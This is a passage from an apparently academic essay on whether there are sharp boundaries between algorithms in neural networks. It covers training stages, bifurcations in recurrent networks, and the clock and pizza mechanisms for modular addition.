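*Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* (Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe, 2025) gives a minimal example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn and has to learn to output the input unchanged. Any two weights whose product is 1 solve the task, and the loss has a saddle point where both weights are zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly when they are tiny.

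If the loss is half the squared error for an input of 1 and the weights are equal, their product p changes at the rate 2p(1 − p). If both weights start at 0.001, p takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If they start at 0.000001, p takes 12.7 units to reach 0.1, but again only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait but not the rise, so the rise looks more like a jump on a graph of the whole run, although p still passes through every value in between.

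A larger linear network learns the independent components of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) describes this for networks whose starting weights have a typical squared size of about ρ. A component of strength σ appears at about time log(1/ρ)/(2σ). As ρ shrinks, each component is learned more abruptly relative to the length of the run.

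But as the network and its task grow, the strengths of neighbouring components get closer together, and the steps merge into one continuous process. This is the opposite of what happens when water freezes, where the transition gets sharper as the body of water gets larger. Martin and colleagues also show that the network's internal directions begin to line up with the task while the loss is still at its starting value, so the mechanism can change during a plateau in the loss.

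Stages of this kind can look like a series of strategies. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues trained mice to lick a water spout in one of two zones of a virtual corridor. A pattern on the wall showed which zone would give a reward. The mice first licked everywhere, then in both zones, then in the near zone and, if it gave no reward, the far one, and finally in the zone the pattern indicated. A two-layer network went through the same four strategies. The slope of its loss shrank as the network approached each strategy and grew as the network left it. The researchers had chosen the network's inputs to make these strategies possible, which makes the match with the mice weaker evidence.

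Mathematicians have proved only for certain cases, such as linear networks and two-layer networks with particular data, that training moves from saddle to saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls a proof covering all of training an open problem, especially for deeper networks. It is also unclear why networks usually learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026) suggests that these patterns may just be unusually common in the training data. In that case, the order of the stages would depend more on the data than on the geometry of the weights.

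### Transitions and paths

Bayesian transitions happen as the number of examples grows, and stages happen as training continues. Both concern which region of parameter space a learner occupies. Neither gives a value of t at which a network on a fixed path switches algorithms, because the posterior density changes smoothly along the path.

Defenders of the view can reply that they don't need such a point if the middle is empty, but they still have to choose how low the density must be to count as empty. In the subroutine example, suppose a setting counts as part of the subroutine's region if its density is at least 1% of the density at full strength. The region then extends down to a strength of about 0.52 with 20,000 examples, but only to about 0.79 with 100,000. A network with a strength of 0.6 would be inside the region at the smaller data size and outside it at the larger one, even if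 none of its weights changed.

As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner can shift its probability from one region to another without giving much to the space between them. A network trained by gradient descent has to move through that space in small steps. The grokking network, for example, relied on a mixture of methods for thousands of training steps. This view therefore leaves many partly trained networks unlabelled.

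The number of examples also differs from the length of training, since a network can train on the same examples many times. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) defends the comparison as a method in which researchers derive predictions by modelling training as an idealised Bayesian process, then test them on networks trained in the ordinary way. Wang and Murfet describe the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis, not a theorem, but their success in changing which rule networks learned supports it.

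*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes more direct evidence from earlier work, in which a function's estimated posterior probability correlated well with how often SGD found it. This is encouraging, but because the result concerns functions, it can't show that SGD and a Bayesian learner would choose similarly between two mechanisms that compute the same function.

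Even if training did separate the algorithms, the labels would depend on more than the network itself. A network whose weights were set by hand to t = 0.5 on the multiplier path would have a definite mechanism, in which both multipliers contribute equally. It would work this way even though training rarely produces such networks. Defenders of the view can accept this, because they want to explain why researchers keep finding a few distinct algorithms in trained networks, not to classify every possible setting of the weights.

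## The view that a change in long-run dynamics marks the switch

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same weights to its own state. Mathematicians have an exact criterion for when two such networks behave the same way in the long run. The criterion depends only on the networks themselves, so it can also classify networks that training never produces. On this view, a recurrent network switches algorithms at the weight settings where its long-run behaviour changes in kind.

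### Resting states and bifurcations

The state of a recurrent network is the list of its units' activations at one moment. A fixed point, or resting state, is a state where the network stays unless disturbed. It is stable if the network returns to it after any small disturbance. An attractor is a state or set of states that the network settles into from all nearby states. The simplest attractors are stable fixed points. Another kind is the stable limit cycle, a loop of states that the network repeats forever.

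Two networks are topologically equivalent if some relabelling of states turns the trajectories of one into the trajectories of the other, running in the same direction. The relabelling can stretch and bend the space of states but can't tear it, so equivalent networks have the same number of resting states and limit cycles, with the same stability. Topological conjugacy is stricter and requires the timing to match too. If f and g move two networks forward by one step and h is the relabelling, then

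h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, use conjugacy to make precise the idea that two systems perform the same computation.

A network is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves it topologically equivalent to the original. A bifurcation is a weight setting where the network's topological type changes. If each type counts as one algorithm, the labelling is complete, and it fails to be robust only at settings that are not structurally stable. Such settings are usually rare in systems with one or two dimensions. But Stephen Smale found higher-dimensional systems that no sufficiently small change can make structurally stable. In larger networks, the labelling could therefore fail to be robust across a whole region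 of weight settings instead of only at a thin boundary.

### A unit that remembers one bit

The simplest useful example is a single unit with feedback of strength w:

dx/dt = −x + w·tanh(x).

The first term pulls the state x back towards zero and the second pushes it away. The unit rests where the two cancel, at x = w·tanh(x). Since tanh(x) is closer to zero than x for any nonzero x, the only solution for w between 0 and 1 is x = 0. After any input ends, the state therefore eventually returns to zero, leaving no trace of the input.

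Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so dx/dt is about (w − 1)x. When w is greater than 1, small states grow instead of shrinking. The growth stops because tanh levels off, which creates two stable resting states, one positive and one negative. The unit now stores one bit, which records whether its input was positive or negative.

Mathematicians call this change from one resting state to three a pitchfork bifurcation. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that it happens at a feedback weight of exactly 1 in a similar unit that updates in discrete steps. *Estimates on the domain of validity for Lyapunov-Schmidt reduction* (2024) finds it at the same value in a pair of units that excite each other.

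This boundary needs no tolerance, and it reflects what the unit can do, because only a unit with w above 1 can keep a bit forever. Its position depends on the other parameters. With a constant input of 0.1, the second stable state appears only when w reaches about 1.30. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives the complete map for a closely related unit, in which the boundary is two curves that meet at a point.

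### Finite trials

Real networks run for a limited time. If the unit starts at x = 0.01, its later states are roughly these:

| Time | w = 0.5 | w = 0.99 | w = 1.01 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.0090 | 0.0110 | 1.9 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.0037 | 0.027 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.0000005 | 0.17 | 1.9 |

In a trial of 10 time units, the starting state shrinks to about 90% of its initial value at w = 0.99 and grows to about 110% at w = 1.01. The state will eventually decay to zero at 0.99 and settle near 0.17 at 1.01, but a little noise could hide the difference during the trial. The units at 0.5 and 0.99 differ much more over the same period, although both are on the same side of the boundary.

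For any fixed duration, the final state varies continuously with the weights, so the repaired version of Furman's argument applies to recurrent networks too. Longer trials make the boundary easier to see. Near w = 1, a small increase in w changes this unit's state at time T by about T·x(0) times the increase, where x(0) is the starting state. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, derive similar growth for several standard kinds of bifurcation. Disturbances fade slowly near a bifurcation, so the effects of a changed weight build up from step to step.

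Bifurcations also matter for training, which is a reason to care about long-run dynamics rather than some other property that jumps. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, studied recurrent networks of rectifiers and proved that the slope of the loss becomes infinite at one kind of bifurcation, where a resting state or cycle moves off to infinity. The slope falls to zero at another kind, where a resting state or cycle meets the border at which a rectifier switches on or off. The connection with learning is looser in practice, though. Eisenmann and colleagues cite one earlier study that found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, and Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn that a peak in sensitivity doesn't always mark an exact bifurcation.

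### Types of solution in trained networks

If long-run behaviour separates algorithms, networks trained on the same task should fall into a few types. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first tested this on a network with two units and four weights, whose state had to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 time units. They trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights. Some learned a resting state near the target, others learned a limit cycle that passed close to it, and others passed through the target before fading to zero.

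Some of these solutions formed isolated regions in weight space, but others lay on one continuous band that crossed a bifurcation. As the weights move along this band, the network keeps solving the task, but its long-run behaviour changes in kind at the exact point where they cross the bifurcation. The representation problem seemed to rule out this kind of boundary.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after the same interval. They ran each trained network for much longer than a normal trial and reduced its behaviour to a small graph showing which groups of states led to which. Four graphs covered 93% of the networks on this task. In one example network, the first pulse alone could trigger the output, which never mattered in training because the second pulse always came in time.

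When networks had to add up one of two signals, depending on the context, Turner and colleagues found only differences of degree, not distinct types. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which networks trained on the same task had very different weights but the same arrangement of resting states. Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks in that work left networks less freedom because they required an informative output throughout the trial, not just at the end.

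Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to wait after a cue and then respond. Some networks timed the delay by moving through a region of slow points, where the state barely changes, while others used a limit cycle. The two mechanisms gave equivalent results within a trial, but afterwards networks of the first kind settled down while those of the second kept repeating the response. Limit cycles became more common when the delay was longer or when the network had to produce no output for a while after responding.

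One smaller network changed mechanism during training. It began with a line of slow points, which gradually curved round, and ended with a limit cycle. A limit cycle either exists or doesn't, so an exact boundary lies somewhere between these stages. But "slow" is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how slowly the state must move before the network counts as using slow points. The curved stage in the middle also fits neither description well.

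Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how far apart solutions are instead of sorting them into types. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, they trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses, generating waves and tracking a position. Harder versions of a task made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. These results compare average distances, so they don't show whether the networks form separate groups. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work.

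Their measure of distance, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), also doesn't test for topological conjugacy. It fits a matrix to each network's dynamics and measures how closely the two matrices can be matched by a rotation or reflection. Godara and colleagues show that DSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems and none between systems that are not conjugate. Their alternative searches only through genuine relabellings of states. It correctly identified conjugate systems that DSA got wrong, but the family of relabellings they gave it included the right one. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) gives another way to search for a relabelling between trained networks. When such a search finds only an approximate match, the investigator again has to decide how much error to accept.

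The types found so far may also depend on how researchers usually train networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises a network for activity similar to that of earlier networks. The resulting networks still solved standard tasks but kept information in changing patterns of activity instead of resting states or slow regions.

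### Differences that equivalence exaggerates or misses

A network that remembers an angle would ideally have a ring of resting states, one for each angle. This arrangement, called a continuous attractor, is not structurally stable, so almost any change to the weights destroys it. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a six-unit model of how fruit flies track their heading. The ring broke up into between 2 and 12 separate resting states.

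The rest of the ring survived as a track along which the state drifted slowly. Ságodi and colleagues prove that such a track persists under small changes if the network returns to the ring quickly after being pushed off it. They also prove that the average memory error is at most the elapsed time multiplied by the fastest drift. If the angle never drifts faster than 0.0001 radians per step, the average error after 256 steps is at most 0.026 radians, or 1.5 degrees, regardless of the number of resting states. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 1 radian.

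Ságodi and colleagues found similar tracks in networks they trained to remember an angle or to update one while turning. They used five network designs in three sizes, with ten networks of each. The number of resting states varied, and a few networks had limit cycles instead. Networks with different numbers of resting states could perform equally well over the 256 steps used in training and then diverge. If topological equivalence defined algorithms, these networks would run different algorithms, and no trained network would run the ideal one. Ságodi and colleagues instead group all the networks together as approximate continuous attractors. This seems closer to what researchers mean by a shared mechanism, but it requires a judgement about how slow the drift must be.

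Networks with equivalent long-run dynamics can also differ greatly. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies linear networks that receive a number and have to output it after a delay. It looks for the solutions that minimise total activity plus a penalty on the size of the weights. When the penalty is strong, the best network holds the number in a single pattern of activity that fades very slowly. When it is weak, the signal carrying the number passes along a chain of patterns and grows until it reaches the output at the right moment.

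A continuous range of solutions connects networks that hold a number in place to networks that pass it along a chain. In a simplified version, the best chain length is proportional to λ^(−1/4), so reducing λ to a sixteenth of its value doubles the length. But the activity in all these networks eventually fades to zero, and any two linear networks of the same size with this property are topologically equivalent, so no bifurcation occurs anywhere in the range.

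One could require the relabelling to preserve the network's output as well as its trajectories. That would separate the two mechanisms, but also nearly all the networks in between from one another, because almost any change to the weights slightly alters how the output develops over time.

### Networks that stop after a fixed number of steps

Feedforward networks and most transformers pass their input through a fixed number of layers and then stop. The |x| network and the modular addition network have no long-run behaviour in which a bifurcation could occur. Kurtkaya and colleagues suggest that future work could match the mechanisms of recurrent networks to ones in transformers, but they don't say how.

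Applying conjugacy layer by layer doesn't work for feedforward networks. In a recurrent network, the same relabelling has to work at every step. In a feedforward network, each layer has its own weights, so one could choose a new relabelling after each layer. If two networks have layers of the same width and no layer loses information, one can match each state in the first to the state that the same input produces at the same depth in the second, even if the networks compute different functions. If the final outputs also have to match without relabelling, the test only shows whether the networks compute the same function, not whether they use the same algorithm.

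Layers that lose information are different, because no relabelling can restore what they lose. But whether a layer loses information again depends on its rank, which arbitrarily small weights can change.

Repeating the same weights can itself create gaps between solutions. A network that must turn 1 into 4 with one multiplication needs a weight of 4, but if it multiplies by the same weight twice, the weight can be either 2 or −2, and no path of correct solutions joins them. Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear network with two units. The solutions for a single step formed a continuous plane, while those for two steps with the same weights also split into separate branches. Most transformers have different weights in each layer, so they lack this source of separation.

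Defenders of the view could apply it to transformers that reuse the same layers, since these could run beyond their usual number of steps. They could also point out that a language model feeds each word it generates back into its input. But the modular addition network answers in a single pass, before any such feedback could begin.

Another substitute is to ask whether a signal grows or shrinks between the start and end of a run. For the single unit with feedback, very small signals switch from shrinking to growing at w = 1, however short the run. But a signal that starts at 1 grows only if w is greater than 1/tanh(1), or about 1.31, so the boundary depends on which signal the investigator chooses. Researchers can also compare the shapes that a network's activations form instead of how the activations change over time, as some have done with the circuits that networks learn for modular addition.

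## The view that the two algorithms are one: clock and pizza in modular addition

If A and B are one algorithm described in two ways, a path between them needs no boundary, because every network on it can have the same label. The best-studied dispute of this kind concerns the trigonometric method for modular addition. Some researchers think networks learn two distinct versions of it, the clock and the pizza, while others think these are the same algorithm.

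The dispute has attracted attention because it bears on the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If that is true, what researchers learn from one network should carry over to others. Two unrelated circuits for a task as simple as modular addition would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### Adding angles and averaging points

Both versions place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n, n is the modulus, and k is a whole-number frequency.

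The clock is the method that Nanda and colleagues found. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza doesn't multiply one input by the other. It averages the two points, which gives

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies between the centre and 4, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 6. The midpoint of 10 and 10 is at 10, opposite 4. All three pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite pizza slices.

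To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle and ignore which side of the centre it is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two rectifiers are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it can make the lead very small. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The pizza algorithm therefore can't distinguish them, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10.

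When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With a modulus of 59 and k = 1, the factor for two numbers 29 apart is only 0.027, so a little noise could change the answer. A second circle with k = 2 can help, because it puts the same two numbers almost next to each other, and the factor there is 0.999.

### Two measurements

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much information a transformer takes from each position in its input. Because these amounts depend on the input, attention can multiply one input by another, as the clock requires. In the other transformer the amounts were constant, so attention only added the two inputs' points.

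Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the clock from the pizza. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small movements of a's point with how it responds to small movements of b's point. The pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so the responses should match. In the clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so they generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% in the network with constant attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention.

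Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. If the difference determines the score, as in an ideal pizza, distance irrelevance is 0. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues also simplified the networks by keeping only some of the circles. With a single circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. With the six most important directions in its embeddings (the points that represent the numbers), it got 91.4% right. The ordinary network got every sum right with six directions, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs even with only one circle.

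They identify a pizza by its output pattern, rather than by any particular circuit, because of a short proof. The proof shows that any symmetric weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y equals cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y. Networks that begin by adding the two points therefore tend to have the extra factor cos((x − y)/2) in their scores, whatever their later layers do.

### The attention rate

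Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers between these two extremes. If M is the matrix of attention amounts that the network calculates and J is a matrix of ones, the modified network uses

αM + (1 − α)J.

The attention rate α is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. Networks with a low rate mostly looked like pizzas, and those with a high rate mostly looked like clocks. In wider networks, the change from pizza to clock came at a higher attention rate, perhaps because their linear layers can do more while attention still supplies only one number for each pair of positions.

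Each point in the paper's plots is a separately trained network. Two networks trained with α at 0.50 and 0.51 may have quite different weights, and nobody moved one gradually into the other. The paper's "sharp phase transition" therefore shows which solutions training reaches at different values of α, not where a path through weight space crosses from one algorithm to the other.

The position of the line also depends on two cut-offs. Zhong and colleagues drew it by sorting the networks by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, though elsewhere they give 0.4 as the usual cut-off for distance irrelevance. They also describe the change as continuous and suggest that some networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

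The attention rate doesn't determine which version a network learns. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues found a wide transformer with fully ordinary attention that met their definition of a pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They also followed one network with ordinary attention through training and saw a pizza-like pattern appear early and gradually fade. This training run is much closer to a path through weight space than the plots are, and Zhong and colleagues report no sudden switch during it.

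### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

One reply is that the clock and the pizza implement the same abstract algorithm in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* calls this algorithm an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that have no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. A number below 91 is then determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only one that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. To add modulo 91, one can therefore add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and find the number that fits both results. The numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7 form a coset, as do those that leave the same remainder on division by 13, so the answer is the one number below 91 that is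 in both cosets.

The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up like this. In the approximate version, waves replace the remainders. One of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequency k = 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, adding 7 to a number moves it around this circle twice and then 1/59 of a turn further, so 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours on the circle. A unit with this frequency responds to a run of neighbours, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Units with one frequency leave many possible answers, and combining units with several frequencies narrows these to the correct one.

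This takes only a few frequencies. The paper proves a bound for scores that add up one cosine for each of several randomly chosen frequencies. For a modulus of 59, the bound implies that with five frequencies, the correct answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring 0.5 or more above every other answer. For a modulus ten times as large, seven frequencies are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in clock and pizza architectures and in networks without attention.

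The networks also had similar first layers. In almost all cases, the input to a first-layer unit was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the units with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. Later layers differed more, because in transformers they also contained waves in a + b, which the clock needs.

This is good evidence that the clock and the pizza share an abstract algorithm, but it doesn't show that they are the same at every level of detail. The paper compares its abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and accepts that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. Its definition of an approximate coset also allows runs long enough to cover the whole circle, so the finding that the units follow waves is stronger evidence than the fact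 that approximate cosets can describe them.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the two kinds of transformer use different circuits. They start from the same description of a first-layer unit. Before the rectifier acts, its value is

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves and can differ from unit to unit.

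Consider all the units that share a frequency. For each pair of inputs they produce a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. If φ₁ = φ₂ = φ in every unit, the unit's value equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All the units then depend on just two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The matrix of the units' values has rank 2, and the points lie on a flat disc. If the two phases vary independently, the units depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately. The rank is then 4, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b.

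Neither case produces the clock's circle, on which a point's position depends only on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. This conclusion depends on their description of the units, because a unit that carried a wave in a + b could produce the circle.

They tested the description on four architectures: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two simpler networks without attention. One of the simpler networks adds the two inputs' embeddings, while the other concatenates them, placing them side by side so that later layers can treat them differently. In each of two networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, a pizza and a clock, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among a group of first-layer units. In a network that concatenated its inputs, four directions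 accounted for about 25% each.

Their larger experiment used at least 703 networks with one hidden layer. For each unit, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. When a unit's phases match, this pair lies on the line a = b. Most units in the first three architectures were close to the line, while those in the concatenating networks were spread widely. The two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance between distributions, and the concatenating networks were at least 0.17 from every other kind.

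They also compared shapes by their Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A network that adds modulo 59 gives only 59² = 3,481 points, and separate points have no loops. Persistent homology addresses this by joining points that lie within some distance of each other and gradually increasing that distance. Loops and hollows appear and later fill in. Those that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the underlying shape, while brief ones probably result from where the points happen to lie.

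Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this method to networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 random starts for each. In both kinds of transformer and in the networks that added their inputs, the first layer usually gave a disc, and later layers gave a disc or a circle. The concatenating networks went directly from a torus to a circle. The method sometimes reported a disc in the final scores too, but in every such case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole. Although Betti numbers are whole numbers, deciding whether a small hole counts still requires a tolerance.

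The two kinds of transformer are similar, but the small difference between their distributions was statistically significant. Units in the transformers with ordinary attention lay further from the line a = b, and a few of them carried a wave in a + b. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds much more clearly, with a distance of 0.78, though it didn't classify every network correctly. On the same measurement, both were even further from the networks that added their inputs. The paper's appendix concludes that the transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all three share the pizza's disc.

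### A continuous path from pizza to clock

The theorem about discs and tori doesn't seem to provide the boundary that the representation problem requires. Rank is a whole number, so it exactly separates networks with rank 2 from those with rank 4, but even the smallest phase mismatch can raise the rank above 2. If the phases in one unit drift slightly apart, the rank usually becomes 3, and if they drift apart in two units, it usually becomes 4.

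An exception occurs when the gap between the phases is the same in every unit, which rotates one input's circle relative to the other's and leaves the rank at 2. Zhong and colleagues found something like this when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings. In one pizza network, the two circles were misaligned, and the strongest scores came at a nonzero difference between the inputs.

A simple construction shows what happens when the gaps vary. Give each unit the phases φ + ε and φ − ε, with φ spread evenly around the circle and ε spread evenly between −S and S. Let the unit's outgoing weight for candidate c be cos(wc + 2φ). With many units, the score for c is proportional to

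(average of |cos(w(a − b)/2 + ε)|) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

At S = 0 this is exactly the pizza's formula. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the corresponding pattern in trained transformers with constant attention. In the network they studied most closely, the phase of each unit's outgoing weights was almost exactly double the phase of its input. They showed that such a layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The approximation error was 3% to 5%.

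At S = 90°, the two phases are independent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a network of this kind gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. The average in the formula is then 2/π for every pair of inputs, so the extra factor no longer depends on the difference between the inputs. The network's scores follow the clock's formula, although the network only adds the two waves and applies a rectifier.

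Increasing S from 0 to 90° therefore gives a continuous path from pizza scores to clock scores:

| S | Rank | Variation outside the disc's plane | Factor for equal inputs | Factor for opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 4 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 30° | 4 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 60° | 4 | 29% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 90° | 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With enough units and an odd modulus, every network on this path gets every sum right. The weakness on nearly opposite inputs disappears gradually along the path, but the rank jumps as soon as S is nonzero, when almost nothing else about the network has changed.

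The jump is also in the wrong place to support Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' argument. The transformers' units are not perfectly aligned, so exact rank would probably group most of these networks with the concatenating ones. Grouping them with the pizzas instead requires ignoring small departures from the disc. For example, if the group includes every network in which two directions account for at least 99% of the variation, it extends to an S of about 10°.

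Distance irrelevance doesn't mark a good boundary on this path either. In the ideal network, it is zero for every S below 90°, because the difference between the inputs determines the correct answer's score. At 90° it is undefined, because these scores don't vary. In a trained network it changes gradually, but its value depends partly on how much the scores vary for unrelated reasons.

### Pizza units with clock outputs

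Yip and colleagues found that a real network can combine features of both versions. Their main network had the constant attention expected of the pizza version, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula.

To find out why, they split each rectifier into two parts, using relu(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the part of the scores that came from the absolute values, the result was reversed: the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The network was using the pizza's method and then correcting its weakness. Each unit also carried a weaker wave of twice its main frequency, which added a term proportional to

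−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This term raises the correct answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. In the ideal case, adding 0.42 times this term narrows the extra factor's range from 0–1 to 0.42–0.72. The correction seems common, since about 84% of units in Yip and colleagues' other networks also had a second wave at double the main frequency.

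The first-layer units suggest that this network is a pizza, but its scores look more like a clock's. In the shorter paper *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both kinds of transformer contain pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like terms later. On this account, "clock" and "pizza" are better names for parts of a computation than for whole networks.

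Researchers still use the older tests. *Grokking Can Be Steered* applies distance irrelevance to networks trained with many different learning rules, gets values between 0.976 and 0.990, and concludes that none of them uses the pizza. It also notes that a good fit to one formula can't show which algorithm a network uses, because each formula explains 81% of the variation in scores generated by the other. But these networks concatenate their inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that concatenating networks form a torus. As the path above shows, a torus can give clock scores without the multiplication that originally defined the clock. The distance irrelevance values are therefore good evidence that these networks don't use the pizza, but much weaker evidence that they use the clock.

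### The next pair of algorithms

The case for treating the clock and the pizza as one algorithm is fairly strong. The two kinds of transformer have similar first layers, and a continuous path joins the two scoring formulas without loss of accuracy. If the algorithm is called "addition with a few waves", that name applies along the whole path.

But this solution works only for pairs of algorithms that the broader name covers. A network that has memorised its sums doesn't add with waves, so calling the clock and the pizza the same algorithm doesn't help us decide when memorising ends during grokking.

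The broader name also covers methods that researchers might want to distinguish. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes three idealised networks for modular addition. One uses cosine waves throughout, another uses square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, and the third uses square waves for the inputs and cosine waves for the outputs. The paper proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of units grows. Mixing the two kinds of wave in changing proportions gradually turns a cosine wave into a square one, so anyone who considers these different algorithms still has no sharp boundary between them.

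Zhong and colleagues also found networks that may not fit the broader description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of their deeper ones, met their strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, and the plots of the clock and the pizza mostly exclude them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the two-dimensional circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. The circle is clearly common, but its frequency may depend on the training set-up and on how strictly researchers define a circle.

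Large language models are a harder case. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama models use ordinary base-10 addition even for questions about hours and months. Asked for the time four hours after 18:00, a model uses units whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and their combined activity indicates 22. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes in *a geometric calculator* groups of units that specialise in remainders modulo 2 or 5. These two remainders determine the last digit of a sum, so this part of the method resembles the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem.

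Llama and the small networks therefore both add by combining waves. The small networks use waves that fit their modulus, while Llama uses waves suited to decimal numbers and then has to convert the sum into an hour or a month. Whether the two methods count as one algorithm depends on whether that conversion matters.

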